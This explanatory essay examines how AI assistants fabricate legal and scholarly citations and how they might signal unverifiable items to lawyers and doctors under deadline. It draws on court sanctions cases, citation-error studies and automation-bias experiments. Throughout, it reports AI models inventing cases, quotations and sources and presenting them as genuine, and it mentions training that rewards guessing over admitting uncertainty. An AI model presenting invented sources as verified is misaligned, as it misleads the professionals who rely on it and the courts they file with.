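# How an AI assistant should signal what it cannot verify to professionals working to a deadline

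## What an assistant cannot verify, and why it matters to professionals

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and draft documents using a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Professionals ask them for facts that another person can check. Lawyers ask for court decisions, researchers for references, doctors for doses and consultants for figures. Some of what they get is invented, which is usually called "hallucination". The form that has caused the most public trouble is the fabricated reference, a citation, quotation or source produced by a model that does not exist as described.

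A litigator with a brief due in two hours asks an assistant for six cases that support one proposition in the argument she has written. The assistant has no case database, but it can still produce six citations, each with party names, a volume and page number, a court and a year. Some or all of them may be real. Someone has to check each one against an independent record. Asking the model again whether the cases exist does not verify them, because the second answer comes from the same source as the first. Court rules require the lawyer who signs the brief to check them, whatever the deadline, but the assistant's output affects how much she has to check and whether she has any reason to doubt a particular case.

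### How a model writes a citation with no record behind it

A model writes text one small piece at a time, picking a piece that is likely to follow the text so far. American case citations suit this process well because they follow a fixed pattern. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of citation errors in court filings, explains the pattern using *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the parties. The reporter citation, "997 F.2d 762", means that the decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series. The pincite, 767, is the exact page that supports the point. The parentheses contain the court and the year.

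A model trained on many case citations can fill each part of a citation with something of the right type, but the process doesn't include looking up the case. The most likely continuation is usually correct for a famous case, which appears often in the training text. For an obscure case, the model may have learned the format of a citation but very little about the case itself.

The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which ChatGPT produced for a brief in 2023. Each of its details had the expected form, but no real case matched the combination. Judge P. Kevin Castel traced the details in *Mata v. Avianca*. The reporter citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court, and the docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The opinion named three real judges as its panel, one of whom sits on another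 circuit.

After this first stage of learning, developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and testing tend to reward guessing, because under accuracy-style scoring a model that always guesses outscores one that admits it is unsure.

### Four situations

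An assistant may be unable to verify a case for quite different reasons, and the litigator would need to know which one applies.

With no search tool, as in her request, the assistant cannot check any of the six citations against a source, including any that are right. The standard remedy is retrieval, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model before or while it answers. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a connection that lets several popular assistants search CourtListener, a free case database run by the non-profit Free Law Project.

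Paywalls then limit what an assistant can retrieve. Judicial opinions are in the public domain in the United States, but Liu and colleagues report that the federal courts' records system charges by the page and that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 a query. Free databases also lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers, so an assistant may find *Aves v. Shah* but be unable to confirm page 767. It can perhaps tell the litigator where to look, but not what a paywalled opinion holds.

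When a search for a citation finds nothing, that is a reason to doubt the citation, but it doesn't prove that someone invented it. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of the missing ones used the numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, the two large subscription services. People can also dismiss an empty result too easily. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT in *Mata*, testified about his reaction when opposing counsel could not find his cases: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed."

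Finally, even when a source is real and the assistant has its full text, the claim it is cited for can still be in doubt. Hicks says CourtListener's lookup tool confirms that a case exists and shows where to read it, but that checking whether the case supports the point "still takes a careful read". A later court may also have overturned the decision. This is the problem the litigator is least likely to notice under time pressure, because a quick lookup succeeds and looks like verification.

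### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues examined court filings that contained AI errors and sorted the errors into five kinds. The examples below come from those filings, except the incorrect pincite, which the researchers made by altering a correct citation.

| Kind of error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | A database lookup |
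| Case name mismatch | A plaintiff's lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* as 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | A database lookup |
| Incorrect pincite | The citation points to page 511 of volume 830 of the Federal Reporter. The supporting passage is on page 514. | The opinion, with official page numbers |
| Verbatim misquote | The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two* put a sentence about courts' inherent powers in quotation marks and attributed it to *Chambers v. NASCO*. The sentence is not in that decision. | The text of the opinion |
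| Content misrepresentation | A defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that defamation plaintiffs must identify the precise words at issue. The opinion contains nothing on that. | The text of the opinion and someone to read it |

One citation can contain several of these errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's shorter account of the same study, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, sorts the errors by the work it takes to catch them. A database lookup exposes a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but catching the others requires access to the opinion. The litigator could look up six citations in a few minutes, but reading six opinions closely could take the rest of her two hours. Content misrepresentation most needs that close reading, and the researchers consider it the most likely of the five errors to distort the outcome of a case.

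### How often models invent cases

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models had solved the problem by giving 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. They wrote the prompts by working backwards from real filings in which courts had found invented material, so the requests resembled what litigants had probably typed. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no real case or if the case name did not match the reporter reference.

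The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from November 2025. That increase was statistically significant.

These percentages apply to single citations, and a brief contains many. If errors were independent, a request for six cases would return at least one bad citation about 7% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and about a third of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. These estimates are rough because real errors probably cluster in difficult requests, but a rate that looks small for one citation can still leave the litigator with a serious chance of filing something false.

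Newer models also added to the work of checking by putting more citations into each document and drawing on less famous cases. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, which other decisions had cited a median of more than 500 times. For GPT-4o models, the median fell as low as 105. A less famous case may fit the argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to recognise it on sight or notice that something about it is wrong.

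The test counted only the two kinds of error that a lookup exposes, so the true rates of bad citations were higher. All eight models were the defaults for free ChatGPT users, the last dates from late 2025, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The figures are good evidence that progress was uneven over those two years, but they do not give the error rate of a paid model connected to a case database in December 2026.

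### What reaches the courts

*Mata v. Avianca* was an injury claim by a passenger whose knee was struck by a serving cart. Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief in March 2023 without reading any of the authorities it cited. At least six of the cited decisions did not exist. The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and the court ordered copies. Schwartz and LoDuca then filed what they presented as excerpts of the decisions. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings on such fabrications, ChatGPT had generated those excerpts as well.

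Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, and he based his finding of bad faith on what the lawyers did after others had questioned the cases. Schwartz had tried to look up *Varghese*, failed to find it, and kept silent. The litigator's two-hour deadline makes this kind of mistake easier, but Schwartz and LoDuca made it even though they had obtained an extra month to prepare their reply.

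Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Demir reports that 1,264 of the 2,203 cases counted in October dated from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

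The number of cases has fallen during 2026. Robert lists 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure will rise, if only because more than five weeks of the quarter remained. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he does not regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts. In May, Liu and colleagues described a problem that was still growing, but their chart shows a running total, which can only go up, so the quarterly figures are a better guide to the trend.

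Many of the people in the database are not professionals. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded the records on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Worldwide, Hicks puts the number of cases involving lawyers at more than 800. The US lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The lawyers' entries are the relevant ones for professionals, because people without a lawyer often have no subscription to a legal database and may never have heard that an assistant can invent a case.

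None of this gives an error rate. Charlotin includes a decision when the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Nobody knows how many invented citations both the opposing side and the judge missed.

### The same failure outside law

So many examples come from law partly because court proceedings are public and an opponent has every reason to look up a citation. In other professions, fewer people check citations. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. After Deloitte delivered its report in July 2025, a welfare academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist. These included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that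 she had not written them, though she had written a real book on the rule of law and blog posts with similar titles. The academic also found a real article by Terry Carney cited under a false title, and said that the report used it to support a position the article argues against.

Deloitte told the government that its staff had used generative AI for "completing and formatting citations" and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. A language model asked to complete a citation may invent whatever details are missing. The department demanded the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, and Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Deloitte would pay a partial refund. Deloitte corrected the references and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

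The scale is larger in research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### Five views of what the assistant should do

A signal is anything in the output that indicates an item may be unreliable. A signal that casts doubt on a correct item is a false alarm, and a wrong item that carries no signal is a missed error. Overreliance is when the user accepts an AI output that is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. People who build and study assistants disagree about which signal, if any, the litigator should get with her six cases.

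1. The assistant should supply the cases and leave the checking to her, because she signs the brief and answers to the court for it.
2. It should abstain from any case it cannot verify, which means declining to supply the case while telling her that it cannot do so reliably.
3. It should give her the cases with a hedge, meaning words or numbers that state less than full confidence, and it should have good calibration, so that 80% of the cases it gives with 80% confidence turn out to be right.
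4. It should give her a source for each case, or the steps for finding and checking one, so that verification takes as little of her two hours as possible.
5. It should change the draft itself, either by putting a flag on each citation to mark it as unverified or by leaving a placeholder, a visible blank where the citation would have gone.

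## The view that checking is the professional's job

On the first view, the litigator gets her six cases as she asked for them, without flags, gaps or percentages, and checks them before she files. One argument for this is that she signs the brief. She also probably subscribes to Westlaw or Lexis, so she can open opinions the assistant can't reach, and she has spent years learning to judge whether a decision supports a point.

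She has a duty to check all six cases, even if the assistant attaches warnings to only two. Those warnings could even do harm, because the other four cases would then look safe, and one of them may be an error the assistant missed. If the assistant attaches no warnings, she has no reason to treat some cases as safer than others.

Warnings on correct items also waste time. Suppose an assistant gets 6.57% of its citations wrong, the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. Suppose also, for illustration, that it flags 80% of the bad citations and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 citations, the litigator would see about 24 warnings, about 19 of them false alarms. After checking a dozen flagged cases and finding that they are real, she might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

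Another argument is that when several people or systems share the checking, each can assume that someone else has done it. Giving the whole task to the person who signs removes that excuse, and courts have firmly taken this position.

### What courts and bar bodies require

The American Bar Association publishes the model conduct rules on which most US states base their own. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which treats independent checking of AI output as part of a lawyer's duty of competence. The committee said the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Appeals courts have since given lawyers much less discretion when checking the citations in a filing.

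Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, set out the position of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where she is chief judge. The court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact in a reply brief that Heather Hersh had signed. In one of the five, Hersh claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed it. The court concluded that she had used AI to draft much or all of the brief and had not checked it. It ordered her to pay $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

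The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered a rule requiring people filing documents to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court agreed, dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website.

Hersh's explanation also shows a problem with assuming that professionals have good databases to check against. She blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and named six services. The court reviewed the case summaries on three of them and found none of the suspect quotations. It noted that a fourth, Google Scholar, has no summaries, and that the remaining two, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. A lawyer who compares an assistant's citation with an AI-written summary has not verified the citation, even if the summary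 comes from a legal research company.

In June the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained the duty at greater length in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order disciplining two California immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds. Briefs in their case cited two decisions that do not exist, attributed quotations to opinions that do not contain them, and misdescribed real decisions. Their firm employed not-yet-licensed law graduates to write the legal arguments. It prohibited generative AI and told the graduates to check their own citations. Sethi and Rounds admitted that they did "not normally vet" the citations when they reviewed a brief.

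The judges called this "an extraordinary confession". They said that a lawyer who signs a filing attests to having reviewed it and to being responsible for its accuracy. The lawyer therefore breaks the rules by signing and filing a document that cites an invented case, and it generally doesn't matter whether the case came from a machine or a person. The lawyer must also read the authorities and decide whether they support the argument, not just confirm that each case exists and is roughly on topic.

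One citation in the reply brief shows why the court asks for so much. Sethi cited *Singh v. Gonzales* for the principle that minor translation errors do not justify disbelieving an asylum applicant. *Singh* is a real decision and the citation is correct, so a lookup would have found it. But the decision concerns a late motion to reopen a case and does not discuss that question.

The Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state in every filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used generative AI. The judges said the sanctions were severe because the two men had afterwards called the invented cases typographical errors, and because Rounds had denied three times at oral argument that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible.

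A lawyer can also be liable for a colleague's failure to check. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge sanctioned Lenden Webb, a lawyer in Fresno, California, primarily for failing to supervise another lawyer at the same firm who had submitted fabricated citations.

### What the duty leaves open

The judges in these cases were deciding what lawyers owe a court. They had no software developer before them and no reason to ask how an assistant should present a citation. The Ninth Circuit quotes a committee note that its rules "do not directly regulate the process" by which a lawyer produces a filing. The litigator's duty would be the same whether her six cases came with flags, with links to the opinions or with neither. But the assistant should still make her checking easier, just as doctors should write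 legibly even though pharmacists must check prescriptions.

The lawyer's duty to check justifies an assistant that doesn't signal what it cannot verify only if professionals do check, or at least if signals would not make them check more. A signal would add little if every lawyer read every case, but if many do not, an invented case is more likely to reach a judge when the assistant hasn't flagged it.

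Punishment does not guarantee checking either. In June 2025, a magistrate judge in another case found that Hersh had "acted recklessly" and wrote that he trusted she had learned the importance of diligence. She gave the court a sworn statement about her firm's measures to reinforce professional standards. About three months later, she filed the reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations. We can't tell from one lawyer's record how sanctions affect the profession.

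A court also cannot count on the other side to find what the signer missed. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not point out in their answering brief that citations were fabricated. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a fee dispute in Mississippi, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which both sides filed briefs with citations invented by AI. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case, so both parties lost their counsel.

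### Whether experts catch wrong advice when time is short

Court rulings can't show how often experts accept wrong advice, but experiments can, and medicine has produced the most useful ones.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts with and without a time limit: 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of a pathology team. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in images of stained tissue were tumour cells, a figure that affects whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable.

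Each expert judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with a prediction from an AI system. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers used a working image-analysis model and did not plant errors in its output. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

To measure reliance, they compared three numbers: the expert's first estimate (*I*), the AI's prediction (*A*) and the expert's final estimate (*F*).

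Reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

A score of zero means the expert kept their first estimate, and one means they adopted the AI's prediction. An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI prediction of 60% and settled on 40% would score 0.5.

They counted automation bias separately, using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. A case counted if the expert's first answer, given alone, was on the correct side of the cut-off, but the AI's answer and the expert's second answer were both on the wrong side.

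| Measure | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI's prediction | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements | 19.42 | 27.79 |

Some of these results favour the first view. AI advice made the experts more accurate on average, and they often kept their own judgement when the AI disagreed. They abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of consultations, with or without the countdown.

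The countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI, by a statistically significant amount. A separate statistical model of the final estimates gave a similar result. Without the countdown, the experts' own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's prediction 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, so the experts weighted the two almost equally.

When experts did abandon a correct judgement, their errors were larger under time pressure. This finding is weaker than it looks in the table because it rests on 19 cases in each condition, the errors varied widely within each group, and Rosbach and colleagues reported no significance test for the difference. With so few cases, the study could also have missed a real change in the 7% rate.

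The 7% figure is a share of all 560 consultations, including those in which the AI was right, so the chance that an expert who starts out correct will give way to a wrong prediction must be higher. The experts moved from the wrong side of the cut-off to the correct side, following correct advice, 29 times, and moved the wrong way 38 times. Following the AI against their first judgement therefore hurt more often than it helped when the question was whether a sample was fit for sequencing. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same estimate twice and no group repeated the task without AI.

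More experienced experts relied somewhat less on the AI. The researchers sorted the experts into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, or about 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest, all else equal. Experts who were more confident when working alone also relied slightly less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and average confidence rose when the AI was present. It isn't clear which causes which, because agreeing with a machine may itself make people feel sure. Either way, how confident a professional feels while using an assistant is a poor guide to whether she needs to check.

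A pathologist with ten seconds can only judge the image again, whereas the litigator can look up a case and get a definite answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how far deadlines push experts towards a machine's answer than of whether they would open a database. Earlier research on the effect of deadlines is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another that found less.

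The effect of wrong advice can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment did not test the effect of a deadline.

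So when the suggestion was wrong, even the best group answered incorrectly more often than not. The researchers chose the error rate and deliberately built up trust first, so the percentages don't predict what happens in a clinic. But the opening run of correct suggestions resembles the experience of a lawyer whose assistant has given her good citations for months.

### Physicians with a chatbot and 75 minutes

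Both of those experiments used image-reading systems. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used a chatbot, which is closer to the litigator's case. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes a case. They could consult conventional diagnostic resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

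Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed recommendations also listed the correct diagnosis first in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

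These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole difference came from those three, the loss on each would be about twice as large, or 28 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that bad information, not automation bias, explains the result. The trial's design does not rule this out. Both groups had ChatGPT's advice available, so the trial compared good advice with bad advice. Because no group worked without AI, nobody can tell from the scores whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. A physician who carefully considers a plausible but false recommendation, and gives it reasonable weight, may reach the wrong diagnosis without deferring blindly to the AI.

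The objection affects what needs fixing. If the physicians trusted the machine too much, more training or a different attitude might help. If they reasoned sensibly from false information, that information has to be corrected or flagged. Either way, the result is awkward for the view that checking is the professional's job, because these were trained physicians with other resources at hand, and as a group they did not find and correct the errors in the time allowed. But the trial gave everyone the same 75 minutes, so it cannot show how much the time limit contributed.

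### More time does not always lead to more checking

One might reply that professionals would check properly if they had more time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied the time available, though their participants were 393 lay people recruited online. They played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water. They had seven documents, some untrustworthy or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Some had ten minutes and others 30. The researchers also varied whether a chatbot was available for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all.

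With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start wrote the best essays, scoring 3.80 on average, compared with 2.75 for those without it and 1.86 for those who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. People who began on their own scored about 5.8 whether or not they got the chatbot later, while those who had it from the start scored between 4.5 and 4.7. Most of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, but the overall reversal was.

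With the extra 20 minutes, people who had started with the documents improved a lot, while those who had started with the chatbot improved much less. The people who had started with the chatbot did not go back to the documents much more while writing, even with three times as long. Among people with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it, and were worse at judging which sources were trustworthy (34.0% right against 44.3%).

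The chatbot in this study described the documents accurately in the researchers' tests, so the study does not measure whether people catch invented facts. Its participants were not experts, and nothing depended on their essays. Still, the study suggests that the litigator's habits matter as well as her deadline. If she begins with the assistant's six cases and builds the argument around them, she may spend an extra hour polishing the argument instead of reading the opinions. People with very little time did better by starting with the chatbot, which also explains why she would begin that way.

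### How time runs short in real cases

In litigation, the last person to see a document often has little time to check it before the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a November 2026 ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware on three lawyers involved in a brief with authorities invented by AI. One was local counsel, a lawyer based in the area who works on a case with colleagues from elsewhere. He told the court that he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three had violated the conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

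The local counsel's lack of time did not change the finding that he had broken the rules. His willingness to accept the blame may have reduced his penalty, as the appeals courts said candour would have helped Hersh, Sethi and Rounds. An unmarked draft is a particular problem for local counsel in his position because he did not see the exchange with the assistant, may not know which citations came from it, and has the least time to find out.

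*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another Delaware case from that month, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in the state's Court of Chancery. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, and gave the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

In January, the other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, Rollo's side filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Correcting those would have meant reading the decisions, which takes much longer than deleting quotation marks. Whatever the reason, a lawyer who knew more than most about AI tools had now filed the same false propositions twice, the second time after an explicit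 warning.

Lack of time does not explain every case. Sethi and Rounds had a routine in which the people who signed briefs did not read the cases. They did not blame a deadline, and the routine would have led to the same result without one. The lawyers in *Mata* were not short of time either. An assistant designed only for users in a hurry would not serve professionals who have time to check but believe someone else already has.

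### Notices that the assistant can make mistakes

Supporters of this view usually accept one kind of signal, the standing notice. Many chat assistants display a line near the text box stating that the assistant can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice doesn't interrupt anyone or raise false alarms about particular items, and it reminds professionals of their existing duty to check.

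The same notice appears whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can't help anyone tell the two apart. If each of the litigator's six case citations has a 6.57% chance of being false before she reads the notice, each has the same chance afterwards. The notice can only work by making her check more overall.

Most of the evidence on whether general warnings do this for professionals is indirect. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had received 20 hours of training, a much stronger measure than a line of small print, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial could not test whether it reduced the damage, but it did not prevent it.

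The legal profession has had several years of general warnings. Elrod lists news stories, training sessions for lawyers, scholarly articles and appeals from judges, and observes that false citations in her circuit's courts increased regardless. The law firm in *LNU* banned generative AI, and invented cases still appeared in its briefs. These examples show that general warnings are not enough, but not that they have no effect, because a lawyer who reads a warning, checks her brief and removes a false citation before filing doesn't end up in a court ruling.

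General warnings have a legal effect. Elrod wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risks of filing unverified AI output. An on-screen notice weakens that plea further, which helps a court deciding on a sanction and a company defending its product. It helps the litigator much less, since she presumably already knows that the assistant can be wrong.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a newer trial, tested a general warning together with a specific one. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour for each case. Each rating was an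 average from three language models of different families.

The group with the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers gave the general figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so the trial can't separate their effects. But only the ratings could show a physician which of the six recommendations to doubt. If the litigator has time to read only two of her six cases closely before she files, she also needs to know which ones to doubt, and a standing notice doesn't help her choose.

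## The view that the assistant should withhold what it cannot verify

On this view, the assistant gives the litigator only the cases it has verified or is nearly sure of, and tells her that it can't reliably supply the rest. The argument is that withholding a real case does less harm than supplying a false one. She may need only a few minutes to find the real case on Westlaw, but if she doesn't notice that a case is false, the citation goes into the filing, and Demir notes that appeals courts now respond with fees, fines and referrals to the bar.

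Abstaining also protects people who never saw the exchange with the assistant, such as the local counsel in Delaware. If the AI tool had never supplied the invented cases, he could not have filed them.

### How sure the assistant should be

Suppose a correct citation scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong citation scores −*k*, so that *k* measures how much a wrong citation costs compared with what a correct one is worth. If a citation has probability *p* of being correct, supplying it scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. Supplying it beats abstaining only when that figure is above zero:

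*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the assistant should supply a citation if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With *k* = 10, the probability that the citation is right must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. With *k* = 0, any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining, which is why tests that score only accuracy reward guessing.

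*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a version of this rule that Chow published in 1970. An error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of *c*, and a system should answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − *c*. The two versions agree when *c* = 1/(1 + *k*). The system doesn't need an exact probability, only whether it is above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, the system should answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

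The table applies the rule to the litigator's six cases, with made-up probabilities.

| Case | Chance it is correct | Average score if supplied, *k* = 1 | Average score if supplied, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.30 |
| F | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.60 |

With *k* = 1, the assistant should withhold only case F. With *k* = 10, it should supply A, B and C and withhold the others, because supplying all six would score −6.54 on average, while supplying only those three would score 2.01.

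The right value of *k* depends on how well she checks. Suppose a false citation that she catches does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one that reaches the judge does 100 times as much harm. If she catches 90% of false citations, *k* averages 10.9 and the cut-off is about 0.92. If she catches 99%, *k* is about 2 and the cut-off is about 0.67. A careful checker therefore loses more when the assistant abstains often, but the assistant rarely has enough information to predict how careful she will be.

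The rule also requires a separate probability for each case. An assistant that knew only its average error rate would have to treat all six alike. If 5% of its citations were wrong, for example, it would supply every citation when *k* is below 19 and none when *k* is above 19.

Models that can abstain already behave as if they had a cut-off. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That corresponds to a *k* of about 3.3, which is too low for a lawyer who thinks a false citation does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good.

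### Refusing the request or withholding one case

An assistant can apply the cut-off to the whole answer or to each case in it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six cases in the table are correct is about 22%, so an assistant that applies the cut-off to the whole answer would refuse the request. The litigator would then lose A, B and C along with the doubtful cases.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) argues against withholding an entire long answer because part of it is uncertain. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and withholding all of them over one uncertain date leaves the reader with nothing. The paper proposes making only the uncertain part less specific, for example by giving the year instead of the exact date.

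If the assistant withheld only the individual items it could not verify, the litigator would get cases A, B and C, the legal argument, a description of what the missing cases would need to hold, and search terms for finding them. The assistant would also have to tell her that it had left cases out, because she asked for six and might otherwise conclude that there were only three.

### What models do when they cannot recall a citation

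Abstention matters most when an assistant works from memory. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models without a search tool on 23,646 items built from 1,000 US court opinions. In one task, the model read a lawyer's question based on an opinion and had to name the authorities the court cited. One question concerned a passenger in a vehicle that police in New Jersey searched without a warrant. In another task, the model was given some of the court's citations and had to supply the rest.

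The score, from 0 to 100, combined the share of the model's citations that were on the court's list with the share of the list that the model found. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 on the first task and 6.35 on the second. A model that named six cases, one of which was on a court's list of 24, would score 6.7.

Chen and colleagues also measured whether models abstained when they failed. Their Misleading Answer Rate (MAR) takes all the responses that scored 40 or less and calculates how many of them named a specific case or citation:

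MAR = (responses that scored 40 or less and named a case or citation) / (all responses that scored 40 or less)

The rate covers the two citation tasks and a third in which models had to identify a case from an anonymised account of its facts. It was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and lowest for GPT-5-mini, at 89.24%.

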